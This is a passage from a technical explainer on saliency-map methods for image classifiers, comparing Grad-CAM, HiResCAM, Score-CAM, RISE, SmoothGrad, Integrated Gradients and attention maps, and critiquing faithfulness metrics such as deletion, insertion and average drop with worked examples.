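One way to measure what the averaging loses is to use Grad-CAM's weights to predict how the class score will respond to small changes in the activations. For changes of a given overall size, the worst possible error is proportional to the square root of the summed squared differences between the true derivatives and their averages. In the first example the differences are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so this square root is 2. For HiResCAM it is always 0, because HiResCAM keeps every derivative. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) proved that Grad-CAM can never beat the best approximation that uses one spatial pattern for all the feature maps. On the images they measured,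 even that best pattern accounted for only 30% to 35% of the summed squares of the derivatives, so Grad-CAM must have lost at least 65%.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

HiResCAM comes with a guarantee for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map:

z_c = Σ_k Σ_ij w_k(i,j) A_k(i,j) + b

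The derivative of the logit with respect to an activation is that activation's weight, so HiResCAM's value at a cell is what that position adds to the logit. Before rectification, the map's values sum to the logit minus the bias, and setting all the feature maps to zero at one position lowers the logit by the map's value there. CAM has the same property in networks with global average pooling, which are the special case where all the cells of a feature map have the same weight.

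Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, and the earlier example of the larger of two values shows why. Two layers with a ReLU between them can compute the larger of two positive activations a and b as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b). With a = 10 and b = 8, HiResCAM credits a with 10 and b with nothing, yet setting a to zero would lower the score by only 2. Part of the guarantee still holds in any network, because a cell with no connection to the logit has a derivative of zero, so HiResCAM never highlights it.

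People often find the less faithful map more plausible. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers pairs of heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, for 250 combinations of image and class on the same network. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often chose Grad-CAM's highlight as the one focused on the object. They also tended to find it bigger and rounder. Grad-CAM's maps matched human-drawn outlines slightly better too, with overlaps of 31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other. The network in the crowd-worker study ended in a single fully connected layer, so HiResCAM's maps were exact at the level of cells, and the extra area the workers preferred came from Grad-CAM's gradient averaging.

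In medicine, this extra area can point to the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin show two chest CT scans in which a network had predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall in one scan and the heart in the other. These are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. But the averaging is more drastic in a scan than in a photograph. The 2021 study *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* had to extend Grad-CAM to three dimensions by averaging over height, width and depth, so a single weight covers the whole volume.

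### A network with a blind band

We can only show that a map highlights regions the classifier never uses if we know which regions those are. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) made sure they knew this by cutting connections inside the network.

They first analysed a small network before any training. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, then a ReLU, then max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block), and finally one linear layer. They set to zero all the weights that connect the linear layer to the lower half of the pooled maps. They drew the filters and the remaining weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell is at least

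[(V − 20)/√V] · √(h′w′/16π) · [τ²/(hw)] · ‖m‖

Here h and w are the height and width of the feature maps, h′ and w′ are their height and width after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the pixels corresponding to the cell. The expected value is therefore positive wherever those pixels are not all black, including in the half that cannot affect the output.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because any particular cell in the lower half lights up in only about half of all such networks. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected value of every cell is zero before rectification. Rectification removes the negative values and leaves a positive average. Cells in the upper half behave the same way, which is damaging for Grad-CAM. If the pixels beneath two cells have the same ‖m‖, their Grad-CAM values follow the same distribution,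 whichever half they are in. The heatmap of an untrained network therefore contains no information about which half the network can use.

Training might well change this, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet. They removed its last pooling layer, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and kept all the weights from the lower nine rows to the first fully connected layer fixed at zero. The upper five rows still depend on many pixels further down the photograph, so only the bottom 54 pixel rows, 24% of the image, have no effect on the output. The network was still a reasonably good classifier. Its five highest-ranked labels included the right one for 87.0% of validation photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

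The test images contained two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one in the blind band. For the first dataset, STACK-MIX, the researchers joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For the second, STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to draw one animal above the other. Each dataset has one image for each of 100 animal classes.

Each heatmap's score is its ℓ2 norm inside the band (the square root of the summed squared values) divided by its ℓ2 norm over the whole image. This differs from the share of the heatmap's total that falls in the band. For example, a uniform heatmap with 24% of its total in the band would score √0.24, or about 49%. The table gives the average scores, where 0 is ideal.

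| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Uniform heatmap (calculated) | 49% | 49% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Eigen-CAM, which did worse than a uniform heatmap, builds its map from the main pattern of variation in the feature maps and ignores the class score, so its map could not reflect the cut connections. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that give the masked photograph the highest score. Every method except HiResCAM gives each feature map a single weight, and all of these single-weight methods highlighted the band to some extent.

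Score-CAM's result is the most instructive because the method doesn't use gradients and tests each region on the network itself. Suppose a feature map responds to fur and is active on both animals. When Score-CAM uses it as a mask, both animals stay visible. The class score rises because of the upper animal, but Score-CAM converts this rise into a weight for the whole feature map, including the part over the lower animal. If Score-CAM applies a softmax over channels, all its weights are positive, so no other feature map can cancel the highlight. Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM was small compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of 10 to 13 percentage points for the two methods on STACK-MIX.

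Two animals of the same class are close to a worst case for these methods, because the same feature maps respond to both. A lawn in the blind band would probably be highlighted less. The experiment shows that the error persists after training, but it doesn't measure how large the error is in ordinary photographs.

Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM's map is not fully faithful either, because it omits regions that can influence the logit. Its derivatives are zero in all nine masked rows of cells, so the enlarged heatmap is blank over the lower 61% of the image. That blank area consists of 24% of the image that has no effect on the logit and 37% that can influence it through the upper rows of cells.

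### Is the blindness artificial?

The experiment used a classifier with a band of weights fixed at zero, which nobody would deploy, and its result does not carry over to many ordinary networks. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end the way CAM requires, with global average pooling and one linear layer, so averaging the derivatives loses nothing, and HiResCAM gives the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM.

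The theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues doesn't apply to a ResNet, which averages each feature map before its linear layer and so has no separate weights for the map's lower half that could be set to zero. Yet they defend the theorem's single linear layer by noting that this design has been dominant since ResNet. Because of this averaging, Draelos and Carin had to replace the pooling in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 with an additional convolutional layer and a fully connected layer before they could compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM.

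Those modified networks had no masking, but the two methods' maps still differed on average for all 20 classes. Using a single weight for each feature map causes errors whenever later layers weight the map's cells unequally, even if the network doesn't completely ignore any part of the image. A fully connected layer can learn such unequal weights from ordinary data. For VGG and similar networks, the masked experiment therefore exaggerates an error that also occurs without masking.

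Networks can also develop something like blind spots by accident. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) studied a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next. They traced the failure to padding, the border of zeros that convolutional layers add around their input to keep the grid from shrinking. The padding had produced bands of distorted activations, and a clearly visible light inside one band received a detection score of only 7%. Moving the image up or down made the light detectable again. This is evidence that position can matter a great deal in a normally trained network. It is not evidence that Grad-CAM would mislead in such a case, because the distortion was in the feature maps. Alsallakh and colleagues also expect padding's uneven treatment of image edges to affect ImageNet classifiers less, because the objects are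 mostly away from the edges.

In networks with pooling, Grad-CAM avoids this fault only when it uses the feature maps that go directly into the pooling. If it uses an earlier layer, the convolutions in between can weight cells differently, and the heatmap can again highlight regions the classifier doesn't use. Even a single activation function in between is enough to make the weights differ. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used EfficientNets, which end in pooling, but took the feature maps just before the last activation function. The slope of that function depends on each cell's value, so the derivatives varied from cell to cell, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave different heatmaps. On 859 brain scans, the hottest point fell inside the tumour in 19.9% of cases with Grad-CAM and 25.4% with HiResCAM.

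That score measures localisation. The difference was smaller on the deletion score, a more direct test of faithfulness. It is the area under the class-probability curve as pixels are removed, most salient first, so lower is better. HiResCAM scored 0.442 and Grad-CAM 0.465 on 180 brain scans, and they scored 0.341 and 0.361 on 180 photographs. However, Poolpol and colleagues found HiResCAM clearly behind Grad-CAM on breast MRI. Exactness about derivatives evidently doesn't determine how well a map performs when whole regions are removed.

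### Errors that remain when every cell counts equally

Even with pooling, the heatmap is exact only for the cells of the feature map. Zhou and colleagues extended it to the image by "simply upsampling" it, which highlights the right pixels only if each cell's value comes mainly from the pixels beneath it.

CAM can highlight the wrong region when convolutional layers shift activations away from the pixels that caused them. For example, a 3-by-3 filter whose only non-zero weight is a 1 in the middle of its right-hand column copies every activation one cell to the left. After ten such layers, a bright spot produced by a dog appears ten cells to the left of the dog, perhaps over a lawn. If pooling and a linear layer follow, CAM correctly attributes the logit to the cell over the lawn. The enlarged heatmap then highlights the lawn, even though erasing the lawn might leave the logit unchanged.

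Little in a classifier's training prevents this behavior, although no one expects a trained network to go to such an extreme. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts classifiers with networks trained on a label for every pixel. Training explicitly rewards those networks for keeping the content of each cell close to the matching part of the image, whereas a classifier needs only the right label for the whole image.

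The pixels that can affect a cell form its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width for a chain of layers, where layer l has filters of width k_l and moves them in steps of s_l:

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

Each output of two stacked layers with 3-by-3 filters depends on a region 5 pixels wide if both filters move in steps of 1, but 7 pixels wide if the first moves in steps of 2. The documentation for the *receptive field* software lists a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50. The positions it lists imply that each of the 49 cells in the last layer can depend on every pixel of a 224-by-224 photograph, yet the heatmap assigns each cell a block of roughly 32 by 32 pixels.

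These widths are upper limits, and the typical width is smaller. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of pixels falls off from the centre of the field as a Gaussian and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. If the effective field is narrow and centred on the right block, the heatmap will be roughly correct.

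In deep networks, a cell in the last feature maps may not depend mainly on the pixels beneath it. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) took one cell at a time and altered the image in up to 500 small steps, guided by the gradient, to push the cell's activations towards zero. The pixels that changed most are the ones the cell is most sensitive to. In a photograph of a bear processed by ResNet101, some cells depended mainly on the head or an ear, but others depended on large parts of the body and the background. In the shallowest face-recognition network, cells mostly matched the pixels beneath them, but in the deeper ones, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face. Zhang and Günther illustrate this with only one image of each kind, so it's hard to say how common such displacements are. Their method also finds the pixels that could most easily change a cell, which may differ from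 the pixels that gave it its present value.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes a fix that enlarges the map by spreading each cell's value over a Gaussian as wide as the effective receptive field, instead of interpolating between neighbouring cells. The resulting blur more accurately reflects what we can infer about pixels from a cell's value. But the method uses the same Gaussian, centred in the same way, for every cell, so it cannot correct for cells like those in the top row of Zhang and Günther's face networks.

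Small objects are a problem even if every cell depends only on its own block of the image. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' scans, pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, which is about 0.9 of a cell on an 8-by-8 grid. The hottest point fell inside these tumours in 1.3% of cases with Grad-CAM and 5.7% with HiResCAM. Some of these misses may be faithful, since the classifier may have relied on tissue around the tumour. But a heatmap with a single value for the tumour and the surrounding tissue couldn't have distinguished them. Their own method reached 7.3% on the same grid and 27.7% when they added a layer with 30 by 30 cells. They estimate that an object needs to cover about four cells before the last layer alone can place the peak reliably.

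## Maps made from input gradients, random masks and attention

CAM-type maps have one value for each cell of a coarse grid, while an input gradient has one for every pixel. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial, describes the simplest input-gradient map, which shows the gradient's absolute value at each pixel. Discarding the sign is often reasonable, because an object can matter equally in two photographs where its gradients have opposite signs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball: brightening a dark ball on a bright background may lower the "ball" score, and brightening a white ball on a dark background may raise it.

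Input-gradient maps usually look like speckle, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. The speckle might be faithful, if the network is sensitive to those scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues suspected instead that the derivatives fluctuate over very short distances. They added noise too faint for a person to notice to a photograph, and computed one pixel's derivatives at many points between the original and the noisy copy. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives changed considerably. Both explanations can be true, because the gradient is exactly right about an infinitesimal change to the photograph but may be a poor guide to a change large enough to see.

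### A decisive pixel with no gradient

Saturation is a more serious problem than speckle. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates it with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Suppose a classifier for two-pixel images computes the score

s = 10·f(a) + 0.1·b

and both pixels have the value 2. The score is 10 + 0.2 = 10.2. Setting a to 0 lowers it by 10, and setting b to 0 lowers it by only 0.2. But f is flat at a = 2, so the derivative is 0 for a and 0.1 for b. The gradient map marks only b, which hardly matters. Multiplying each derivative by its pixel value, a common variant, gives 0 and 0.2 and doesn't help.

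Something similar can happen in a trained network that is already confident in its prediction. Dimming a bird's beak slightly barely changes the score because the beak is still recognizable.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at the photograph with an average over noisy copies of it:

M(x) = (1/n) Σ_i ∇s(x + ε_i)

Each ε_i is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye on a random sample of 200 images, so their evidence is about how plausible the maps look.

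In the two-pixel example, SmoothGrad can detect pixel a only if the noise sometimes pushes its value below 1, where the derivative is 10. With σ = 0.4 this happens in 0.6% of copies, and a's average derivative is 0.06, less than b's 0.1. With σ = 0.5 it happens in 2.3% of copies and the average is 0.23, so a small change in the noise level reverses the ranking. Even with σ = 0.5, a can score zero by chance. This happens in about a third of runs with 50 copies, because a never falls below 1 in any of them.

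The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, for example by making a white pixel brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these invalid values.

A smoother map can also hide differences between classifiers. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially, meaning on images altered to raise the network's error. Averaging over more noisy copies made the ordinary network's SmoothGrad map more similar to the adversarially trained network's plain gradient, by up to 1.4 times on a standard measure of structural similarity. They see a risk of misinterpretation. That worry is fair, but the result could also mean that the two networks do rely on similar regions and that speckle had obscured this.

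### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

The straight line that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline image x′ to the actual image x can cross a stretch where the score still slopes, so the method can avoid saturation. Pixel i receives

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Completeness follows from the chain rule. The score changes with t at a rate equal to the sum, over all pixels, of (x_i − x′_i) times the derivative for pixel i. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives s(x) − s(x′), and integrating each term separately gives the pixels' attributions, so the attributions add up to the difference in score.

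With a baseline of zeros, pixel a in the example passes through the sloping part of f for the first half of the line. Its average derivative is 5, so it receives 5 × 2 = 10. Pixel b receives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, and completeness can be used to check that sum. With five equal steps, pixel a would receive only 8, and the total would be 8.2 instead of 10.2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value.

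The result depends heavily on the baseline. If both baseline pixels are 1 instead of 0, the line never crosses the sloping part of f, and a receives 0. The attributions still add up correctly, because the baseline image already scores 10.1.

| Method | Pixel a | Pixel b |
|---|---|---|
| Score lost when the pixel is set to 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0.2 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.4 (expected value) | 0.06 | 0.1 |
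| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 (expected value) | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The recommended safeguard is to choose a baseline with a score near zero. This would exclude the baseline of ones but not a black image, the usual choice. With a black baseline, black pixels receive no attribution, because x_i − x′_i = 0 for any pixel that equals the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this in a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the whale stay unmarked however much the network relies on them.

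Other baselines have problems too. A blurred copy of the photograph biases the map toward fine detail, because blurring barely changes smooth regions. Random noise matches some pixels by chance. Averaging over many random baselines evens out these matches, but researchers still have to choose the distribution.

The same article plots the network's score as the image is brightened from black to the original photograph. The score rises while the image is still very dark and then flattens, so most of the attribution comes from gradients at nearly black images. These images may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's behaviour on them is an odd basis for explaining its answer to a normally lit photograph.

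### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass at ReLU units. Ordinary backpropagation stops the signal at every unit whose input was negative in the forward pass, and guided backpropagation also stops any backward signal that is negative. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units, each with a weight of 1, and the backward signals arriving at them are 3 and −5. The true derivative is −2, but guided backpropagation returns 3. Its maps were the sharpest in Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, but also seemed the worst at telling two objects in one photograph apart. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) explains both observations: the altered pass partly reconstructs the input image, regardless of the network's decision. A sharp outline of a dog in such a map is therefore poor evidence that the network used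 the dog.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dispense with gradients and feature maps. Their method needs only the classifier's output, so it also works on a model whose owner keeps the weights secret. It covers random parts of the photograph thousands of times and gives each pixel the average score of the versions in which that pixel was visible:

S(pixel) = [1/(N·p)] Σ_i score(image × M_i) · M_i(pixel)

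Here M_i is one of N random masks and p is the probability that a mask leaves a given pixel visible. Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by drawing a 7 by 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarging it smoothly, and shifting it by a random distance. Masking every pixel independently would produce unnatural speckle and require far too many samples. In one photograph of sheep, a ResNet50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" marked the only black sheep.

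RISE values are hard to interpret on their own because only the differences between them are meaningful. Suppose the earlier classifier, whose score is the larger of a = 10 and b = 8, has a third pixel, c, that has no effect. When a is visible, the score is always 10. When b is visible, the score is 10 or 8, depending on a, so the average is 9. When c is visible, the score is 10, 10, 8 or 0, depending on a and b, so the average is 7. The irrelevant pixel therefore gets a value of 7, compared with 10 for the most important one. Rescaling the colours hides this offset.

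Those differences are subject to sampling error. With 8,000 masks and p = 0.5, a pixel is visible in about 4,000 masks, give or take 45. The formula divides by the expected count instead of the actual one, so this variation alone shifts each value by about 1%. If an object is large or appears several times, most masks leave the score high, and the real differences between pixels may be no bigger than this error.

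Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the usual mask settings and 32,768 masks, four times the usual number for ResNet-50. The three maps agreed for only 389 photographs. The exact figure means little because Brunke and colleagues set the threshold for agreement themselves, but more computation clearly doesn't guarantee a stable map. For one photograph of goldfish, the runs disagreed when masks left half the image visible. They agreed when masks left a tenth visible, but only as the number of masks approached the maximum.

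RISE also takes a lot of computation. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 forward passes per photograph for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass.

### How much the settings matter

Other masking methods have the same weakness. The sliding-patch method moves a square patch across the image and records how far the classifier's score falls at each position. Bansal and colleagues tested it on a tennis ball 84 pixels wide against a black background. Patches up to 29 pixels wide produced a blank map because no single patch hid enough of the ball to affect the score. On a ball 19 pixels wide, larger patches produced a highlight bigger than the ball. Choosing the patch size therefore requires knowing the size of the evidence, which is part of what the map is supposed to reveal.

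Results were similar for LIME, which hides random groups of small image regions and estimates each region's effect from the classifier's scores. Changing only the random seed could change its map. Averages over a dataset can hide this instability, because one image's map may get better while another's gets worse. A doctor looking at one scan therefore can't rely much on a good benchmark average. Running the method again with another seed or slightly different settings would at least show which highlights persist.

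### Attention maps in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the photograph into patches, commonly in a 14 by 14 grid, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token collects information from the patches, and the classifier computes its logits from this token alone. In each layer, every token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens. These weights, called attention, are positive and add up to 1.

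The simplest attention map shows the weights that the class token gives to the patches in the last layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads. A weight shows how much of a patch's information the class token takes in, but not how that information affects the logit. For example, one patch might have a weight of 0.8 and information that would add 0.1 to the "husky" logit at full weight, while another has a weight of 0.2 and information that would add 3. The first patch contributes 0.08 and the second 0.6, but the map highlights the first.

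By the last layer, a patch's token also contains information from other patches. Attention rollout estimates this mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers. Each layer also adds a token's previous content to its new content, so rollout first averages each attention matrix with an identity matrix. Suppose the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.9 and patch 2 a weight of 0.1. In the layer below, patch 1 attends only to patch 2, while patch 2 and the class token attend only to themselves. Rollout gives patch 1 a value of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 and patch 2 a value of 0.225 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.275, so the order reverses. The equal split between old and new content is a convention, and a real layer may keep far more of one than the other.

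Neither map is specific to a class. The network computes its attention weights before the logits and without using a class, so the maps for "husky" and "flute" are identical. If the two logits depend on different patches, one map can't be faithful to both. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, consider rollout acceptable for bird photographs because each contains a single labelled bird. Rollout is reasonable for checking whether the network attends to the bird or the background, but it can't show why the network chose one species over another, since the beak may favour one and the wing another.

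Kibria and Lafond therefore also use a gradient-weighted rollout. Such methods typically multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the chosen logit with respect to that weight, keep the positive products, and combine the layers much as rollout does. The map now depends on the class, but it still relies on gradients, which only describe the effect of tiny changes.

To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, programmers arrange the patch tokens in their original 14-by-14 grid and treat each embedding dimension as a feature map. They have to use tokens from before the last attention layer, because after it only the class token affects the logits, so every patch has a derivative of zero and the heatmap is blank. Even then, Grad-CAM averages derivatives over patches that the class token weights unequally. HiResCAM removes this fault in convolutional networks.

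### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on a whole family of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the attributions add up as they do in Integrated Gradients (with several baselines, to the score minus their average score).
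- **Linear:** if the score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, each pixel receives what its own function would receive alone.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes people are asking about, and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks meet this last condition.

Suppose an image has one pixel, with a value of 0.5 and a baseline of 0. Three networks all score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the first network's score rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the second's falls from 1.1 to 0.9, and the third's stays at 1. By completeness, the pixel's attribution is 1 − 0 = 1 in all three, so it doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to whole images, because a network can depend on one pixel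 in this way and ignore the rest. An attribution of zero doesn't show the effect of brightening a pixel either, because the score can be the same at the baseline and the actual value but still be steep at the actual value.

The formal statement covers any rule that uses only the attribution to choose between two kinds of local behaviour, such as "rises" and "falls". The rising and falling networks have the same attribution, so the rule outputs "falls" with the same probability q for both. It is correct for the falling network with probability q and for the rising one with probability 1 − q. Its worst-case success rates for the two behaviours therefore can't add up to more than 1, and a coin toss already gives a total of 1.

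This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but trained networks might behave much better than the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small convolutional networks for three image datasets, asking how the score responds when one pixel changes by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. Some of the poor performance must therefore come from the task rather than from completeness. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiment tested only individual pixels, which people seldom use a heatmap to ask about.

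*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so agreement between two methods based on those axioms is only weak evidence that either is faithful.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. If one network relies more on a dog's left ear and an equally accurate one relies more on the right, a single ranking that puts one ear above the other must be wrong about one of the networks. This matters for claims about what networks trained on a given dataset generally use, but it is less of a problem for explaining one network, because its map need not match any other network's.

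Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not cover several cases. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour exactly, which is why CAM's attribution to the cells of the last feature maps is reliable. The gradient, which isn't complete, reliably describes the effect of sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the dependable option is to change the pixels and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a ten-pixel watermark, assuming a limit on how steeply the score can change. With about 20,000 runs, a test of whether altering the pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1% would detect a real effect over 90% of the time and never give a false positive. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the same exhaustive check is infeasible for a whole photograph.

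## Testing a map by deleting and restoring pixels

A photograph has too many combinations of pixels to test them all, so the usual tests of faithfulness use the saliency map's ranking to choose which pixels to change. If the map is faithful, hiding its highest-ranked pixels should quickly ruin the classification, and showing only those pixels should preserve it.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the deletion and insertion scores together with RISE. For deletion, software sorts the pixels from most to least salient, removes them in that order a few at a time, and records the probability of the chosen class after each step. The deletion score is the area under this curve, so lower is better. If p_0 is the probability for the intact photograph and p_n the probability once everything is gone, then

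deletion score = (1/n) · [(p_0 + p_n)/2 + p_1 + p_2 + … + p_(n−1)]

Suppose a photograph has four patches, and a map ranks them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. As the patches are deleted in that order, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and finally 0.05. The score is (0.475 + 0.6)/4, or about 0.27. Another map ranks the same patches 4, 3, 2, 1, and its probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. Its score is (0.475 + 1.6)/4, or about 0.52. The first map has the better, lower score because it ranked first the patch whose deletion lowers the probability most.

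Insertion starts with every pixel removed and restores the most salient pixels first. The score is again the area under the curve, but higher is better. We already have all the numbers for the map that ranks the patches 1, 2, 3, 4. For example, restoring patch 1 gives the same image as the other map's deletion test just before its last step, when only patch 1 was left and the probability was 0.2. The insertion curve is therefore 0.05, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, and its area is 0.52.

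Any map's insertion score equals the deletion score of its reversed ranking if both tests replace missing pixels with the same thing. Often the two tests use different replacements. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) describes a version of the tests that uses black patches for deletion and blur for insertion.

Deletion tests whether the classifier's output depends on the pixels the map ranks highest, and insertion tests whether those pixels alone are enough to produce that output. If an image shows two dogs and either is enough for the label, a map that marks only one of them will do well on insertion but badly on deletion.

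Both scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. A map that gives the four patches the values 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gets the same scores as one that gives them 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, although the first heatmap would be red nearly everywhere and the second would have a single hot spot.

### Average drop and increase in confidence

Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed a cheaper pair of measures in the Grad-CAM++ paper. They multiply the photograph by its heatmap, so that salient regions stay visible and the rest fades, and run the classifier once on the result. If p_i is the class probability for the intact photograph i and o_i the probability for the masked one, then over N photographs

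average drop = (100/N) · Σ_i max(0, p_i − o_i)/p_i

increase in confidence = (100/N) · (number of photographs with o_i > p_i)

A low average drop and a high increase in confidence are supposed to indicate a faithful map. Suppose masking lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6 for one photograph and raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 for another. The drops are 25% and 0%, so the average drop is 12.5%. The increase in confidence is 50% because the probability rose for one of the two photographs.

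Researchers use the name "average drop" for several different procedures. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) keeps only the top 15% of pixels. *FeatUp* (2024) keeps the top half and blurs the rest. *Multi-Head Explainer* (2025) applies the same formula after removing the salient region, so a large drop is good. Gomez and Mouchère give this reversed test the clearer name "average drop in deletion". An average drop of 30% could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on the procedure.

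### Did Score-CAM win its own test?

In 2019, Wang and colleagues compared Score-CAM with other methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the network VGG16. When they hid half the pixels of each photograph, the network's confidence dropped by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM, 47.8% with Grad-CAM, 45.5% with Grad-CAM++ and 47.0% with RISE. Confidence increased for 30.6% of photographs with Score-CAM and 19.6% with Grad-CAM. Wang and colleagues took these results as evidence that Score-CAM is more faithful.

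Score-CAM and average drop measure nearly the same thing. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the class score of the photograph masked by that feature map. A heatmap does better on average drop when the photograph masked by that heatmap has a higher class score. Wang and colleagues point out the similarity when they introduce their weights. Score-CAM will therefore tend to do well on average drop, whether or not its maps are better in other respects.

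The overlap is only partial, because Score-CAM tests feature maps one at a time and never tests the final heatmap. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) chooses the weights according to how the final heatmap performs as a mask. On ResNet50 its average drop was 1.5%, against 12.2% for Grad-CAM, but its insertion score (0.620 against 0.663) and deletion score (0.197 against 0.147) were both worse. On VGG16 its average drop was 1.3%, against 14.2% for Grad-CAM, but its insertion score was again worse and its deletion score only slightly better. A method optimized for average drop can therefore score almost perfectly on it while gaining little or nothing on insertion and deletion.

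Score-CAM also led on deletion and insertion, which is a reasonable point in its defense. Wang and colleagues removed or restored 1% of the pixels at each step. The insertion scores, where higher is better, were 0.386 for Score-CAM and 0.357 for Grad-CAM. The deletion scores, where lower is better, were 0.077 for Score-CAM and 0.089 for Grad-CAM.

Score-CAM's insertion result is weak evidence because insertion, like Score-CAM itself, favors regions that produce a high class score when only they are visible. The deletion result is better evidence because Score-CAM doesn't use the effect of removing a region to build its maps. However, its deletion score was better than Grad-CAM's by only 0.012 and Grad-CAM++'s by only 0.005.

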